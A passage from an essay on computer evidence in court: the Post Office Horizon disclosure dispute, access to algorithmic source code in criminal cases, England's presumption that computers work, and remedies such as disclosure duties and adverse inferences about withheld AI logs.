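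The experiments can't measure this effect, because the researchers supplied the participants with the evidence. A result that Thompson and Schumann describe suggests that people find it harder to look for evidence than to use it. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff asked people how likely it was that a man who belonged to the Bears Club was a professor rather than a business executive. Most wanted to know what share of professors were members, but only half wanted to know the share of executives, which is equally important. When the researchers supplied both figures, most people used both. Likewise, someone who suspects that an AI tool produced a false quotation may ask how often such tools do so and forget to ask how often lawyers do so unaided.

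### The Known Error Log

The dispute over the Post Office's Horizon software shows what can happen when one side controls the records. Fujitsu's support staff described faults, and how to deal with them, in a Known Error Log. In April 2016 the subpostmasters' lawyers asked for it by name. The Post Office's solicitors replied that the claimants had given no factual basis for calling Horizon defective, so disclosing the documents, "if they exist", was not relevant, reasonable or proportionate. But the log was an obvious place to find such a basis.

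The Post Office then changed its reasons. In October 2016 its solicitors accepted that the log existed but said it did not relate to the claim. In its formal defence in July 2017, the Post Office said the log was not under its control, dealt with minor issues and contained nothing that could affect a branch's accounts. At a hearing that October, its barrister called the log "a complete red herring". The Post Office was repeating what Fujitsu had told it, which Fraser found was not remotely accurate. He also found that the Post Office's contract gave it a right to the log, which the Post Office eventually conceded.

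The same barrister suggested letting the experts inspect the log. Both found it highly relevant, and Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, called its entries "a rich source of evidence". Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, noticed that the entries referred to another set of records, called PEAKs, about individual incidents. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 PEAKs in September 2018, two weeks before the experts' reports were due. Fraser wrote that if nobody had challenged Fujitsu's description, the experts and the court would not have learned the extent of the bugs.

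Coyne inspected about ten times as many log entries and incident records as Worden, who described his own approach as "top down" and relied on the calculation that made a bug seem extremely improbable. Before writing his report, Worden proposed to compare the expected cost of any set of bugs with the claimants' total shortfall of about £18 million. If the cost was much less than that, he wrote, the bugs could explain little of the shortfalls, "either collectively or individually". Fraser objected that this threshold would narrow the investigation from the start. The claimants' case was that many different bugs had each affected their accounts, sometimes by only a few pounds at a time.

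This is one of the clearest examples of a statistical approach narrowing a search, though it doesn't show that statistics made the Post Office resist disclosure. The Post Office had refused to disclose the log two years before Worden began work, and it had an obvious interest in winning. Worden found some bugs himself in the entries he sampled. Fraser also criticized the claimants for complaining about disclosure without applying for an order and for failing to ask one of their own witnesses for relevant documents.

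### No evidence without access, no access without evidence

The Post Office's first reply would have required the subpostmasters to show a defect before they could see the records of defects. Cen, Ismael and Zheng found the same "Catch-22" in lawsuits about AI and other automated systems (*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, 2026). A party needs information that only the other side has to justify its request for access, but the other side doesn't have to give access until the request is justified. Many of these cases end before trial. When courts did order disclosure and it revealed clear flaws, the cases often settled.

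Courts can cite general validation studies as a reason to deny access to specific evidence. TrueAllele, like STRmix, is a program for analysing mixed DNA samples. In a 2015 case, *Chubbs*, a California appeals court refused to let a defendant's expert examine its source code, partly because published articles explained the method and validation studies already existed. Cen and colleagues object that a description of a method fits many possible programs, and that the program's creator, who had a financial interest in it, produced much of the evidence. They counted 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order its disclosure in 21 of them.

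In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access to a program's source code. It noted that the program's creator had written six of the seven studies supporting it and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The defence also had evidence that few defendants have, because an earlier court order had made public the source code of FST, a different program that uses the same general method. An audit of that code had found that FST left out some weakly informative data, which its documentation did not reveal and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. These findings about FST helped the defence get access to the code in *Pickett*.

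Refusing access to source code can be reasonable, because for many disputes, running the software on samples like the one in the case would be more informative than reading its code. But a court that refuses both because of the developer's average error rate is letting the statistic replace the investigation.

Courts sometimes acknowledge that specific evidence is missing without helping defendants get it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge had seen the defendant's score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending. Loomis could check the information that went into the program but not how it calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this was enough, partly because earlier validation studies had found the program reasonably accurate. It also required future reports to warn judges that the scores rest on data about groups and that nobody had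 validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

Organizations can also avoid disclosure by arguing that the software made no decisions. Canada's immigration authorities said that a tool called Chinook only displayed applicants' information, but Cen and colleagues point out that it also let officers choose from prepared reasons for refusing a visa. Sometimes the evidence disappears because a developer has updated or withdrawn the model that produced the disputed output.

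### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly before an English criminal court could admit a document it had produced. Parliament repealed the section, and courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In effect, they rely on the general belief that computers usually work.

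The Post Office wanted this change. According to the Law Gazette, one concern was that prosecutions might fail only because the evidence did not meet the rule's technical requirements. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the change resulted from two false assumptions, that computer errors are usually visible to the user and that the user usually causes them. Horizon's bugs were often invisible to subpostmasters, more than 700 of whom were convicted between 2000 and 2015.

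A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that the computer may have failed. The Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon and did not disclose them to the subpostmasters it was prosecuting. The presumption therefore, much like the 2016 letter from the Post Office's solicitors, put the burden on people to produce evidence that their opponent held.

The government began to review the rule on 21 January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) proposed three tiers of scrutiny and would put the burden on the prosecution. Progress since then has been slow. In a debate on 10 March 2026, Lord Beamish supported an amendment on computer evidence and said he thought the government had put the issue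 in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The minister Lord Stockwood spoke of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. In September 2026 the ministry's website still listed the call for evidence simply as closed.

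The Ministry of Justice's main worry in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* is that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down cases, including rape and fraud cases that depend on phone messages. It suggests that the law might treat ordinary messages differently from evidence that software itself generates. This distinction is sensible because a text message is mainly evidence of what a person wrote, while Horizon's software calculated the shortfalls itself. The ministry adds that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading the court.

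India has kept a condition like the one England dropped. According to the Hindustan Times' *Case involving bank records?* (2026), a bill that India's parliament passed in August 2026 makes a bank's electronic record admissible only if the system was working properly throughout the period, or any malfunction did not affect the record's accuracy. A bank officer must also certify the copy. This puts the burden on the party with the records, but it will achieve little if officers sign certificates without checking anything.

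### Remedies and their costs

Judges could exclude the statistic under Rule 403 as too confusing or prejudicial. Koehler and Shaviro suggest that a judge could use the rule against a broad base rate when a reliable and more specific one is available. For example, a court that had a hallucination rate for the tool in dispute could exclude a rate for chatbots in general. The experiments give only modest support for excluding statistics in other cases, since most people give statistics too little weight.

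Excluding statistics can also hurt a claimant who hasn't seen the logs, because an industry error rate may be the only evidence they have to justify requesting those logs. Courts should therefore be willing to consider a rate when they decide whether to order disclosure, even if they would not let a jury hear it later. In *Cincinnati v. Ilg*, the judge excluded the breath test after the health department failed to produce the machine's records. That sanction removes the advantage of withholding records, but it risks acquitting a driver whose reading was correct.

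Another remedy is to teach jurors how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Koehler and Shaviro think a judge or an expert could explain the basic ideas even when nobody can do the full calculation, but they warn that people's opinions may change when they have to express them as numbers. Thompson and Schumann's results suggest the wording needs care. When they told students that 20,000 people in a city would match, the number who committed the prosecutor's fallacy fell from 16 to 3, but the number who made the opposite mistake rose from 6 to 12. In a second experiment, most students failed to see the error in at least one of two arguments, one for each fallacy. An instruction should therefore address both mistakes.

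Instructions would probably do less to reduce the reluctance that Wells found, because his participants already knew that the probability was 80 percent. Instructions also cannot help jurors weigh logs that nobody has obtained.

Disclosure duties address that problem. The rules the parties adopted in the Horizon litigation required each side to preserve relevant documents and disclose those it knew to be adverse, even without a court order. Fraser held that this plainly covered any documents about bugs that might have affected branch accounts. But the duty depends on what a party knows, and the Post Office relied on Fujitsu's account of the log. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

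Disclosure is time-consuming for honest parties too. The average fraud case in Britain involves more than 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The government plans to let police use AI to sort and summarize this material. That would save a lot of work, but a defendant's chance of seeing a crucial document would depend partly on the sorting program. The program's average error rate would be weak evidence of whether it had missed that document.

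Cen and colleagues argue that courts can reduce the cost of access by treating different kinds of access as substitutes. Their proposed test draws on relevance, proportionality and necessity, and uses the legal claim as a baseline for how much access a party needs. Someone who can't see a model's internal workings might learn as much from its logs, permission to query it and enough computing power to run many tests. In a dispute over one legal brief, the prompts and the unedited draft would usually be more useful than the model's source code, and they would reveal fewer trade secrets.

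Finally, a court can draw an adverse inference, which means treating a party's failure to produce evidence as evidence against that party. Suppose a law firm says that an AI tool inserted a false quotation, and the other evidence makes this 30 percent likely. The tool's maker has the logs but offers only a low average error rate. Assume that makers withhold logs 90 percent of the time when the logs would show that the tool was at fault, and 20 percent of the time when they would clear it. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which raises the probability from 30 to 66 percent. If privacy rules or cost raise the 20 percent figure to 50 percent, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the probability to 44 percent.

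The inference is therefore weaker when the company has other good reasons to withhold the evidence. If a company refuses every request as a matter of policy, its refusal to release a particular log is no evidence of what that log contains. The Post Office's refusal would have been stronger evidence about the Known Error Log if the Post Office had read the log.

Courts would also need to decide how to treat companies that keep no logs. If courts penalize only withholding logs, deleting everything becomes the safer policy. Drawing an inference against companies that fail to keep records would remove that incentive, but it could be unfair to a small developer who deleted users' conversations to protect their privacy before anyone complained. Requiring companies to keep the relevant logs once a complaint arrives would avoid much of this unfairness, provided that users complain before the logs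 are routinely deleted.
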